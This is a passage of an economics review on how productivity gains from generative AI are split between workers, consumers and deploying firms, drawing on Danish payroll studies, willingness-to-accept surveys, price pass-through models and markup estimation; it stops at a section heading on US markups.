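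Economists measured how firms share productivity gains with workers long before AI chatbots existed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) cites Card and co-authors, who report pass-through of 5 to 15 percent when a whole firm becomes more productive. It also cites Balke and Lamadon, who used Swedish records to estimate pass-through of 10 percent for a firm's gains and 26 percent for an individual worker's.

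In a perfectly competitive labor market, those last two figures would be 0 and 100 percent. A worker could take her increased skill to another employer, so her own employer would have to pay for it, but she could not take the firm's new machinery. Chatbots fall between these two cases, because skill with ChatGPT is portable and a company's customized system is not.

### The Danish payroll records

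Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Each round produced about 25,000 complete responses, and the 2024 round covered 7,000 workplaces. The researchers then linked the answers to monthly payroll records of earnings, hours and occupation.

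Only about one in five of the people invited completed the survey, so those who did might have been unusually keen on AI. To check, the researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes drew more people, but the answers were much the same.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4 percent if not. But payroll records show the same gaps before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An analyst with pay data from 2024 alone could have mistaken the 9 percent gap for an effect of using AI. In a similar dispute over office computers, Krueger found in 1993 that people who used computers at work earned more, and DiNardo and Pischke later found much the same premium for people who used pencils.

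Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 version of the study, which used payroll data up to June 2024, found no effect on earnings and ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours on average.

The same version reports a pass-through of 3 to 7 percent, with the higher figure for workers whose employers encouraged chatbots. The estimate comes from survey answers rather than payroll records. People were asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings and by how much, and the researchers compared the answers with the time each person reported saving. Since 97 percent reported no change, the estimate depends on the impressions of a small minority. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution because the payroll data are too noisy to detect an effect that small.

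The payroll data limit pass-through to at most about 36 percent, if earnings rose by no more than 1 percent while users saved 2.8 percent of their time. That rules out the 100 percent expected in a perfectly competitive market, but not the older rent-sharing estimates.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extend the payroll data to December 2024. The main text no longer gives a pass-through estimate. The results rule out earnings effects above 2 percent, which, given average time savings of 3.0 percent, limits pass-through to at most about 67 percent. This limit is looser than in the 2025 version, perhaps because the new version compares users with a smaller group of non-users and estimates each year separately. Users' own estimates of the effect on their pay averaged 0.05 percent without employer encouragement and 0.19 percent with it. Dividing these by the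 3.0 percent time savings gives a pass-through of roughly 2 to 6 percent, close to the earlier range.

| Who became more productive | Pass-through to pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A whole firm (Card and co-authors) | 5–15% | Earlier rent-sharing studies |
| A whole firm (Balke and Lamadon) | 10% | Swedish employment records |
| One worker (Balke and Lamadon) | 26% | Swedish employment records |
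| Chatbot users, 2025 version | 3–7% | Workers' own reports |
| Chatbot users, 2025 version | At most about 36% | Danish payroll records |
| Chatbot users, 2026 version | At most about 67% | Danish payroll records |

Errors in reported time savings could bias the self-reported pass-through figure in either direction. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect. If the Danish users saved 1 percent instead of 3, a 0.15 percent raise would be a pass-through of 15 percent. But people who give AI too much credit may overstate both their time savings and their raises, which would make the two look more closely related than they are.

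Heavy users give a stronger test of the payroll result. About one user in six reported saving more than an hour on each day of use, but their earnings did not rise detectably. Neither did those of daily users or people who had adopted chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

### Whether collective bargaining hides the effect

Collective agreements cover about 81 percent of Danish workers. If an agreement fixes pay by occupation and years of service, a more productive worker can't get a raise until the next agreement, and a study of Denmark would provide little evidence about countries with fewer unions.

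Danish collective agreements set pay centrally for about 19 percent of the covered workers in the 11 occupations. For most of the rest, they set only a minimum or leave pay entirely to negotiation within the firm. Most workers in the study negotiate with their employers every year.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no statistically significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations, and most estimates were close to zero. If central bargaining were hiding an effect on pay, earnings should have risen for software developers and marketing staff. Central agreements set pay for practically no developers and only 13 percent of marketing staff, compared with 96 percent of covered teachers. Developers and marketers also reported saving about 6 percent of their hours, compared with 0.7 percent for teachers.

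The test is weaker than it looks because each occupation has far fewer people than the full sample. The 2025 version could generally rule out effects above 6 percent within a single occupation. Marketers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported saving 6.8 percent of their time, so the data are evidence against full pass-through for them, but half of the gain could have reached their pay without being detected. Central bargaining therefore can't explain why pay didn't keep up with time savings, but pass-through could still be several times higher for developers than for teachers.

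### Why pay has barely moved

One possible explanation is that employers intend to keep the gains. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this among German tax advisors, who typically run practices that employ clerks and assistants. The researchers asked the advisors how much of the work in four tax occupations machines could do, then showed a randomly chosen group the estimates of a government research institute, which were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified assistants, 62 percent for tax advisors and 57 percent for auditors. Most advisors had guessed lower.

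Advisors who saw the estimates raised their forecasts of revenue and profit relative to the control group, but hardly changed their forecasts of pay growth. They also planned more training, but did not change their hiring plans or the number of vacancies they advertised.

The researchers chose at random who saw the estimates, so the information caused the difference in forecasts. But these are only forecasts, and the setting favours employers. A national fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisors charge, so a practice that saves time cannot cut prices to win clients and will mainly use the time to serve more of them. In most industries, competition would turn part of the gain into lower prices. Each employer also made a forecast for only one practice. If every practice tries to serve more clients, they will compete for clerks, who are already scarce, and pay could rise more than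 any of them expects.

Another explanation is that much of the saved time never becomes extra output, which leaves employers with little to share. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Just over half used generative AI for work. Those who had used it in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, which is equivalent to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce.

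The survey also asked users how much they produced, with their output before they had AI set at 100. Time saved and change in output were almost uncorrelated (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure at work. People who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output had not changed.

Workers can gain more from extra leisure than from a raise. The office worker's 3 percent time saving is worth $1,500 at her wage. If she spends all of that time on breaks and values it at a quarter of her wage, she gains $375. That is five times her $75 raise, but a study of payroll records would count only the raise.

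The Danish survey points to less leisure than the Korean one. Among users who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Some Danes may have been reluctant to admit to resting, even in a confidential survey. The Korean survey could also make work look like leisure, because its questions covered output on each worker's main tasks. Someone who wrote reports faster and spent the spare hour helping a colleague could report time saved but no extra output. The Korean estimate, adjusted for occupation and other characteristics, is also too imprecise to rule out that about a third of the saved time became output.

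If little of the saved time becomes output, the low Danish pass-through looks less like employers keeping a large gain for themselves. For example, if only a tenth of a 3 percent time saving turns into something the employer can sell, output rises by 0.3 percent, and a 0.15 percent raise gives workers half of that gain.

Some workers may also be in a poor position to ask for higher pay. About 41 percent of Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work. Their managers may not know about the saved time, and a worker who mentions it in a pay negotiation might get more work instead of more money. Others may accept the same pay because the job has become easier or more interesting.

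### Moves into better-paid occupations

Workers can also gain from AI by changing jobs. The 2026 Danish study found that chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupations since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, users were working more in their latest occupation than non-users were, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The effect was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of formal training.

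The earnings of AI users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. I would not credit AI with all 12 points. The comparison group was everyone in Denmark with a job at both dates, most of whom stayed in their jobs, and people who change jobs often get a raise with or without AI. Only 3 points came from moving to occupations with higher average pay. Causality could also run the other way, since people who have just started an unfamiliar job may use a chatbot more often.

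Even if AI caused the whole 4 percent difference in job moves and the whole 12 points of extra earnings, the average user's earnings would be only about 0.5 percent higher. Allowing for trends that began before ChatGPT cuts the difference in moves to 1.3 percent and the earnings gain to less than 0.2 percent. The Danish study can't detect gains that small, but with a 3 percent time saving they would mean a pass-through of roughly 5 to 16 percent, so moves between jobs could matter as much as raises within them.

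### Pay averages and missing young workers

US data on occupations seem to show a much larger effect. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared occupations with high and low AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist. It weighted the less exposed occupations so that their trends before ChatGPT's release matched those of the more exposed ones. After the release, weekly earnings rose by $89 more in the exposed occupations, in 2010 prices, while unemployment did not change.

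The $89 rise is almost 9 percent of pay for someone earning $1,000 a week. Users in a US survey that Humlum and Vestergaard cite reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, so AI could explain the whole rise only if pass-through exceeded 100 percent, even if everyone in the exposed occupations used it. At least part of the rise probably comes from a change in April 2024 to how the government survey behind the estimate records very high earnings. The survey had capped them at $2,884 a week, and it now records the average for the top 3 percent of earners. That change would raise recorded pay most in well-paid occupations, which are also the more exposed ones.

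Average pay can also rise because firms employ fewer beginners. A team of eight experienced people on $60,000 and two juniors on $40,000 has average pay of $56,000. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, average pay rises by 7 percent, although nobody gets a raise and the wage bill falls by 14 percent.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, present the best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners. They used monthly records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, and divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent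 lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent is the gap that has opened between the two groups, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Employment in exposed occupations fell mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and departures have not risen. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that decline, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent. Base pay has changed little, but the records omit bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

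Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it persists when the researchers leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. But exposed occupations also employ more graduates. In the main sample, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. This comparison may remove the effect of something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI mainly replaces knowledge learned at college.

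From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The gap for office professions is therefore fairly well established, but the 19 percent figure can't be generalized to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

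In Denmark, employment of young workers also fell in several exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether the firms adopting AI were responsible, which is impossible with the ADP records because they hide firms' identities. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce the share of their staff aged 22 to 25 relative to other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a relative fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so differences between adopters and other firms can explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the total 0.6-point decline, which is less than a quarter.

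The two studies are compatible. The Danish data end in December 2024 and mostly reflect people asking chatbots questions, whereas the ADP data run 18 months longer and include the spread of agents that carry out whole tasks. Firms may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it. Both teams acknowledge that the decline may have causes other than AI.

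### Entrants, leavers and workers at rival firms

A study that compares current employees who use AI with those who don't can measure both groups accurately and still misjudge what workers as a whole receive. Suppose AI caused the entire 19 percent shortfall. Of every 100 young people who would have had AI-exposed jobs, 81 have them and get a 0.15 percent raise, while the other 19 take jobs that pay 10 percent less. The raises add up to about an eighth of one salary and the losses to 1.9 salaries, so the group loses about 16 times as much as it gains. A payroll study that covered only the 81 would report a small positive pass-through.

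Surveys of workers can also miss people who leave. The Danish survey reached people working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job and left the occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard partly fill this gap with payroll records, which follow everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours did not fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to workplaces that did not. But the payroll comparison cannot include people whom no firm hired, because they had no employer to compare.

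Comparing firms with and without AI also misses how AI affects workers at the firms without it. Randomly assigning AI to whole towns would reveal this spillover, which economists call the missing intercept.

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think that AI has little effect on non-adopters. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20 percent or so of all hours worked and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their pay. They also built a model in which AI affects non-adopters only by changing the pay or employment of adopters. Since neither changed measurably, the model implies little effect on non-adopters.

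But a small effect on many people can still exceed the raises that the studies are trying to measure. One part of the model's formula, with the other terms set to zero, is

change in pay at other workplaces = share of workplaces adopting × change in adopters' employment / elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1 percent. The Danish data don't rule out a 2 percent fall in adopters' employment. With 43 percent of workplaces adopting and an elasticity of 3, chosen for illustration, that fall would lower pay at other workplaces by about 0.3 percent, including for people who had never used a chatbot. The loss would be twice the office worker's 0.15 percent raise.

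A fuller measure would track people rather than jobs. For example, researchers could follow everyone who finished an accounting degree in a given year, whether or not an accounting firm hired them, and compare their total earnings with those of earlier graduates and of graduates in less exposed subjects. This would include people who enter or leave the profession and people at firms without AI. Denmark's population registers already hold most of the necessary records. Separating the effect of AI from other influences on the graduates' earnings would be much harder.

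## Measuring what consumers receive

An accounting graduate who can't find a job because of AI may still use a free chatbot every day, and may pay less for a translation than she would have in 2022. Economists measure her gains as a consumer separately from her losses as a worker. Consumers gain from AI by using the tools themselves, often for free, and by buying from firms that use AI to make products cheaper or better. Market data capture little of the first kind of gain, so researchers mostly ask people what the tools are worth to them. The second kind should affect prices, but many other things also affect prices.

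### Paying people to go without AI

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. All of a free chatbot's value to its users is surplus, but no price reveals how large it is. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored asking large numbers of people online how much money they would accept to give up a digital product. The smallest sum a person would take is their willingness to accept (WTA). It is usually higher than their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for something they don't have. WTA is already net of the product's price because, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, someone who gives up a paid product also stops paying for it.

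The leading estimate for AI comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 American users of generative AI and kept 1,908 of the responses. They offered each person one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and asked whether the person would give up all AI tools for a month in return. They then fitted a logit curve, a standard model for yes-or-no choices, to the answers. After some rearranging, the curve is

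share who keep AI at offer p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

where m is the median WTA, the offer at which half of users would give up AI, and β measures how fast people give in as the offer rises. The median was $11.48 a month.

The mean WTA is the area under this curve. Someone who would hold out for $60 counts as keeping AI at every offer below $60, and so adds $60 to the area. The researchers stopped at their highest offer, $500, and got a mean of $124.50. They multiplied it by the number of users, which they took from a separate survey of AI adoption among Americans aged 18 to 64, and by 12 months:

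$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion. About $31 billion of the increase comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users. The average may have fallen because people who take up AI late value it less than early users do.

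### How a few answers drive the total

The typical user would give up AI for a month for about $11. If every user valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total because some people value AI far more than the typical user does, but it makes the total depend on a small number of them. Twelve percent of respondents offered $500 refused it. At a value of $500 each, this group accounts for $60 of the $124.50 mean. If the offers were evenly spread, only about 270 people received the $500 offer, and about 33 refused it.

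As Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, the $500 cap is conservative, since anyone who refuses $500 may want much more. This also means that the choice of cap largely determines the answer. The published median and mean imply that β is about 0.41. When β is below 1, the area under the whole curve is infinite, so the mean is finite only because of the cap. The table uses the same curve with other caps.

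| Highest WTA counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | about $76 | about $105 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The fitted curve may also be too high near the top, because it implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did.

The cap may have changed between surveys. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a slide deck by Collis, reports the same $98 mean from a survey with a top offer of $400, which it dates to the end of 2024. In that survey, 56 percent of users kept AI when offered $1, 42 percent at $20, 28 percent at $150 and 12 percent at $400. Joining the survey's seven points with straight lines gives an area of $98, half of which lies between the two highest offers. If this is the survey that the paper dates to July 2025, at least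 $12 of the $26.50 rise in the mean comes from raising the cap to $500.

The cap does not affect the median, which also rose, from about $3 to $11. The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. The rise in the median is therefore better evidence than the rise in the mean that the typical user now values AI more.

### Hypothetical answers and real ones

None of the respondents in the AI surveys received any money or lost access to anything. People with nothing at stake may answer carelessly, or name a price they think is fair for their tools.

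Researchers can make the choice real at low cost by carrying out only a few respondents' choices. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents accepted or refused each of a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month. The researchers then randomly picked 1 in 150 respondents and one of the offers, and carried out that person's choice. Since the answers could not change the offer, exaggerating could only cost the respondent money. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a median willingness to accept (WTA) of $37.76 a month from a real-stakes study of Facebook, with a range of about $27 to $52.

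The Facebook work also shows that hypothetical answers can be too low. According to Collis, real-stakes valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. Whether the same holds for AI is unknown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that anonymity makes people less likely to give answers just because they sound respectable. They add that any remaining bias probably affects every survey alike, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. This is a reasonable defence of the growth figure, but it does little to support a claim about who captures the gain, because that depends on the level.

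A real-stakes survey about AI looks feasible. With 2,000 respondents and a 1 in 150 chance of payment, about 13 people would have to give up AI, so offers could go well above $500 without costing much. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to enforce the agreement to give up AI. The study randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI for one day or two weeks and blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants. It cannot measure willingness to accept (WTA) because it admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week.

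The results suggest that users may not know all the ways AI affects their lives. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The trial detected no change in their working time, mood or general well-being. Someone who had not noticed that a chatbot was replacing conversations with friends would leave this effect out of their WTA.

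What individuals would pay for a tool can also add up to more than the group gains from it. In experiments with parents, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that other teenagers' use of AI learning tools raised parents' willingness to pay for them by more than 60 percent. Information about possible harms did not reduce what parents would pay, but it made them more likely to favour a ban in schools. A parent may pay mainly so that a child does not fall behind classmates, and if every parent does so, no child gets ahead. Adding up what each parent would pay would count the fear of falling behind as a benefit.

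### Value that belongs to workers or employers

In March 2026, 48.6 percent of respondents used AI for their jobs, and on average respondents estimated that it supported about a fifth of their work. A quarter had a paid subscription, which in some cases their employer paid for. Using AI for work raised the median valuation by about $9 a month after adjusting for other characteristics.

Some of the $172 billion is therefore a gain to workers. The office worker whose chatbot saves 3 percent of her hours, and who spends them on breaks worth $375 a year to her, would want about $31 a month to make up for losing them. An analyst who adds the consumer surplus to a separate estimate of the value of workers' free time would count her $31 twice. A self-employed designer might ask for enough to cover lost profit, which belongs in the deploying firm's share. An employee might name a sum that reflects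 what AI is worth to her employer, since the question does not limit her to her own loss.

Asking people separately about AI at work and AI at home would reduce the overlap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about the two together, and the $9 difference in medians cannot be used to split the mean.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, study home use through browsing records instead of survey answers. They followed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would mix the effects of ChatGPT with the reasons people adopted it, so they predicted adoption from each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Adopting households spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive tasks such as studying and job hunting. Using a model of how households divide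 their time, they infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. A household that does its own research faster keeps the whole gain, less any subscription fee.

The estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, more than a fourfold increase, is hard to believe. Households whose earlier browsing was one standard deviation more suited to ChatGPT were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it, so a difference of about 4 percent in leisure browsing between the two groups is enough to produce the estimate. If even a small part of that 4 percent has another cause, the estimate is far too high. The data also leave out phones. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, and it supports the view that people at home turn much of AI's help into free time.

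The study also found that younger and richer households were adopting ChatGPT faster and that the gap was widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little link between the income of people who already use AI and how much they value it. Richer households may therefore receive more of the surplus mainly because more of them use the tools.

### Whether consumers capture most of the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of supplier revenue and conclude that consumers capture most of the welfare gains from these tools. On those figures, consumers would receive 92 percent of the total. Collis made a similar calculation for 2024, with $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of US revenue, and got 93 percent.

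The $14.2 billion is a forecast by Gartner (2025), a market research firm, of worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2025. The paper describes it in one passage as global consumer revenue that excludes sales to businesses, but Gartner did not describe it that way, and its analyst discussed spending by organizations. The paper compares US surplus with worldwide revenue on the grounds that the worldwide figure is an upper bound for the US. That would hold if both figures covered the same year and products, but the $172 billion surplus is for 2026. Gartner (2026) now puts spending on generative AI models at $13.0 billion in 2025 and forecasts $28.3 billion for 2026, plus another $36 billion on AI platforms. Using the 2026 figure lowers the consumers' share to 86 percent for models alone, or 73 percent if platforms are included.

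Direct users probably receive more than suppliers collect from them. Stated valuations would have to be about six times too high for the surplus to equal worldwide spending on models in 2026. But the comparison is limited evidence of how all the gains from AI are split. It leaves out what firms gain by using AI, as the paper acknowledges, and AI developers' sales to businesses need separate treatment. Suppliers also have costs, so their revenue is larger than their gain.

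For support, the paper cites an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus as showing that innovators captured only around 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's work, gives 2.2 percent for US businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture 7 percent of the gain from an innovation in its first year, and that this profit then erodes by 20 percent a year as patents expire and rivals imitate or improve on the product. At that rate, the innovator's share falls below 1 percent by the tenth year.

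The 2.2 percent includes only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, so it isn't comparable with the suppliers' 8 percent, which is a share of surplus plus revenue. It is also an average across very different industries. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gain, while weather forecasters keep almost none of the gain from better forecasts. The estimate is a good reason not to assume that inventors receive most of a technology's benefits, but it can't show whether AI developers will be more like drug makers or forecasters. Many of the buyers who receive the other 98 percent are firms rather than households.

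Competition between AI suppliers affects how much of the surplus users keep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that most users find it easy to substitute one tool for another. A user who would have to be paid $124 to give up all of them might switch from one to another over a few dollars. If only one supplier were left, it could charge much more.

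### How cost savings reach prices

Firms in a competitive market pass on their whole saving if they can expand at constant cost. For a monopolist, Weyl and Fabinger derive the pass-through rate

ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1)/εS + κ)

where εD and εS are the elasticities of demand and supply, and κ describes the curvature of demand. With constant cost, εS is infinite and the middle term disappears. With a straight-line demand curve, κ is 1, so ρ is one half.

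Suppose a monopolist can sell 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. It charges $60, sells 40 units and makes a profit of $1,600. If AI cuts the unit cost to $10, the most profitable price falls to $55, which passes half of the $10 saving to customers. Sales rise to 45 units and profit rises by $425. Consumer surplus, the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price, grows by $212.50. Customers therefore receive one third of the total gain.

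When n identical firms each choose how much to produce, with the same demand and costs, the pass-through rate is n/(n + 1) and customers receive n/(n + 2) of the total gain.

| Number of firms with the same AI saving | Pass-through into price | Customers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |

If only one of five firms has the AI, the price falls by a sixth of that firm's saving. Customers gain much more once its rivals have the AI too, as in the call-centre example.

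A monopolist may pass on more or less than half of a cost saving, depending on demand. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, it passes on 150 percent of the saving and customers receive 60 percent of the gain. Weyl and Fabinger expect lower pass-through for practical products that save every buyer about the same amount, and higher pass-through for niche products that some people value far more than others.

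Many firms that use AI sell to other firms, so a saving may pass through several markets before it reaches a household. If a monopoly supplier passes on half of its saving to a monopoly retailer, and the retailer passes on half of what it receives, the shop price falls by a quarter of the original saving. An analyst who looks only at consumer prices would miss what the firms in between kept.

### What has happened to prices

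Evidence on actual price changes is thin. The broadest study is *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, by Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. It classifies 61 US industries by AI use and compares the most AI-intensive quarter of those industries with the rest, before and after the start of 2022. Output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percent a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than the earlier pattern predicted.

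The difference in price growth is probably too early and too large to be mostly the work of generative AI. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022. Energy and food prices surged in the same two years, and industries that rely on energy and materials would have raised prices faster than office-based industries even without AI. In the raw data, prices rose 5.6 percent a year in the less AI-intensive industries and 2.3 percent in the others. The study gives small industries the same weight as large ones and covers prices charged to businesses as well as households. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference.

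Prices on freelance platforms can respond faster, because clients and freelancers agree a new price for each job. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which writing-related freelancers had 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 percent less. This implies that earnings per job fell by about 3 percent, though the mix of jobs may also have changed. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that, over two years, postings for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Content writing is a common use of ChatGPT, so some former clients probably now use it to do this work themselves. Their savings would appear in a WTA survey but not in any price index.

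*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports a few actual prices from interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers. One freelancer said there was an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now do it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template platforms and AI. Another freelancer's client bargained down an offer by saying "I can do this with AI, too."

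These price cuts may be transfers from workers to customers rather than a share of a productivity gain. If a client pays $2 instead of $5 for a logo that takes the designer just as long to draw, the client gains $3, the designer loses $3, and no resources are saved. AI can shift income this way even when neither the worker nor the customer uses it. Researchers need data on working time as well as prices to tell such a transfer from a productivity gain.

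### Better products and higher prices

Customers can also gain from better products at the same price. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, measured this in an experimental market for simple computer games. People designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games without human input. Other participants stated how much they would pay to play each game for a minute instead of a basic version, under rules that rewarded honest answers. On average, they would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The AI's games also beat those of creative professionals, by a smaller margin, and buyers who knew who had designed a game did not favour the human designers.

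Who captures the extra 10 cents of value depends on the price. If both games sell for 30 cents, the buyer's surplus rises from 7 cents to 17 cents. If the AI game sells for 40 cents, the seller captures the whole gain. A price index that treated the two games as the same product would record no change in the first case and a price rise in the second. The AI product's lead may be smaller for products that people use for longer than a minute or that designers spend weeks on.

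*Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) found that larger and more productive US firms are more likely to use AI to set prices, and that doing so helps them grow faster and become more profitable. If some of the extra profit comes from charging customers closer to the most they would pay, consumers lose surplus without any change in the product. The profit could also come from better stock management or other real savings, and the finding on profits alone does not show which.

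The AI boom also raises the prices of some products that have little to do with AI use, and people who never use AI pay these higher prices too. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the boom added 0.3 percentage points to US inflation over the past year on the core PCE index, which covers consumer spending except food and energy, and 0.1 points on the core consumer price index. This is partly because demand from data centers has raised the price of the memory chips used in phones and computers. US consumers spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so an extra 0.3 percent on most of that would cost them more than $50 billion, or about a third of the $172 billion surplus. Using the 0.1-point estimate, the cost would be less than $20 billion.

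## Measuring what the firms that deploy AI keep

A firm that deploys AI keeps whatever part of the productivity gain it does not pass on to customers, staff or AI suppliers. Economists estimate this part from the gap between the firm's prices and costs, from what its accounts and executives report, and from its share price. Each of these measures can suggest that a firm has kept a large gain when it has kept none.

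### Estimating a markup from company accounts

When a firm uses AI to make each unit more cheaply and keeps its price the same, its markup (price divided by marginal cost) rises. A rising markup therefore looks like direct evidence that the firm is keeping the saving, but markups are hard to measure because companies do not publish their marginal cost, and many could not calculate it.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred it from ordinary financial statements. Their method, the production approach, goes back to the economist Robert Hall. It relies on variable inputs, such as materials and much of a firm's labor, which the firm can adjust within a year. A firm that minimizes its costs buys more of a variable input until the last unit costs as much as the extra output is worth, valued at marginal cost:

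w = λ × (ΔQ/ΔV)

Here w is the price of the input, V the quantity the firm buys, Q its output and λ its marginal cost. Multiplying both sides by V/Q and dividing by λ gives

(ΔQ/ΔV) × (V/Q) = wV / λQ

The left side is the output elasticity θ, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of the input. The markup μ is P/λ, where P is the firm's price, so λ equals P/μ. Substituting that and rearranging gives

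μ = θ / (wV / PQ)

The markup is a variable input's output elasticity divided by its share of revenue. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100, spends $70 on variable inputs and has an output elasticity of 0.85. Using 1 percent more of those inputs costs 70 cents and adds 0.85 percent to output, which would sell for 85 cents at the current price. The firm's markup, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost, is therefore 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21.

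Economists take the share of revenue from the accounts and estimate the elasticity by comparing many firms. They do not need to know customers' demand or how the firms compete, so they can apply the method to a whole economy.

### The dispute over rising US markups

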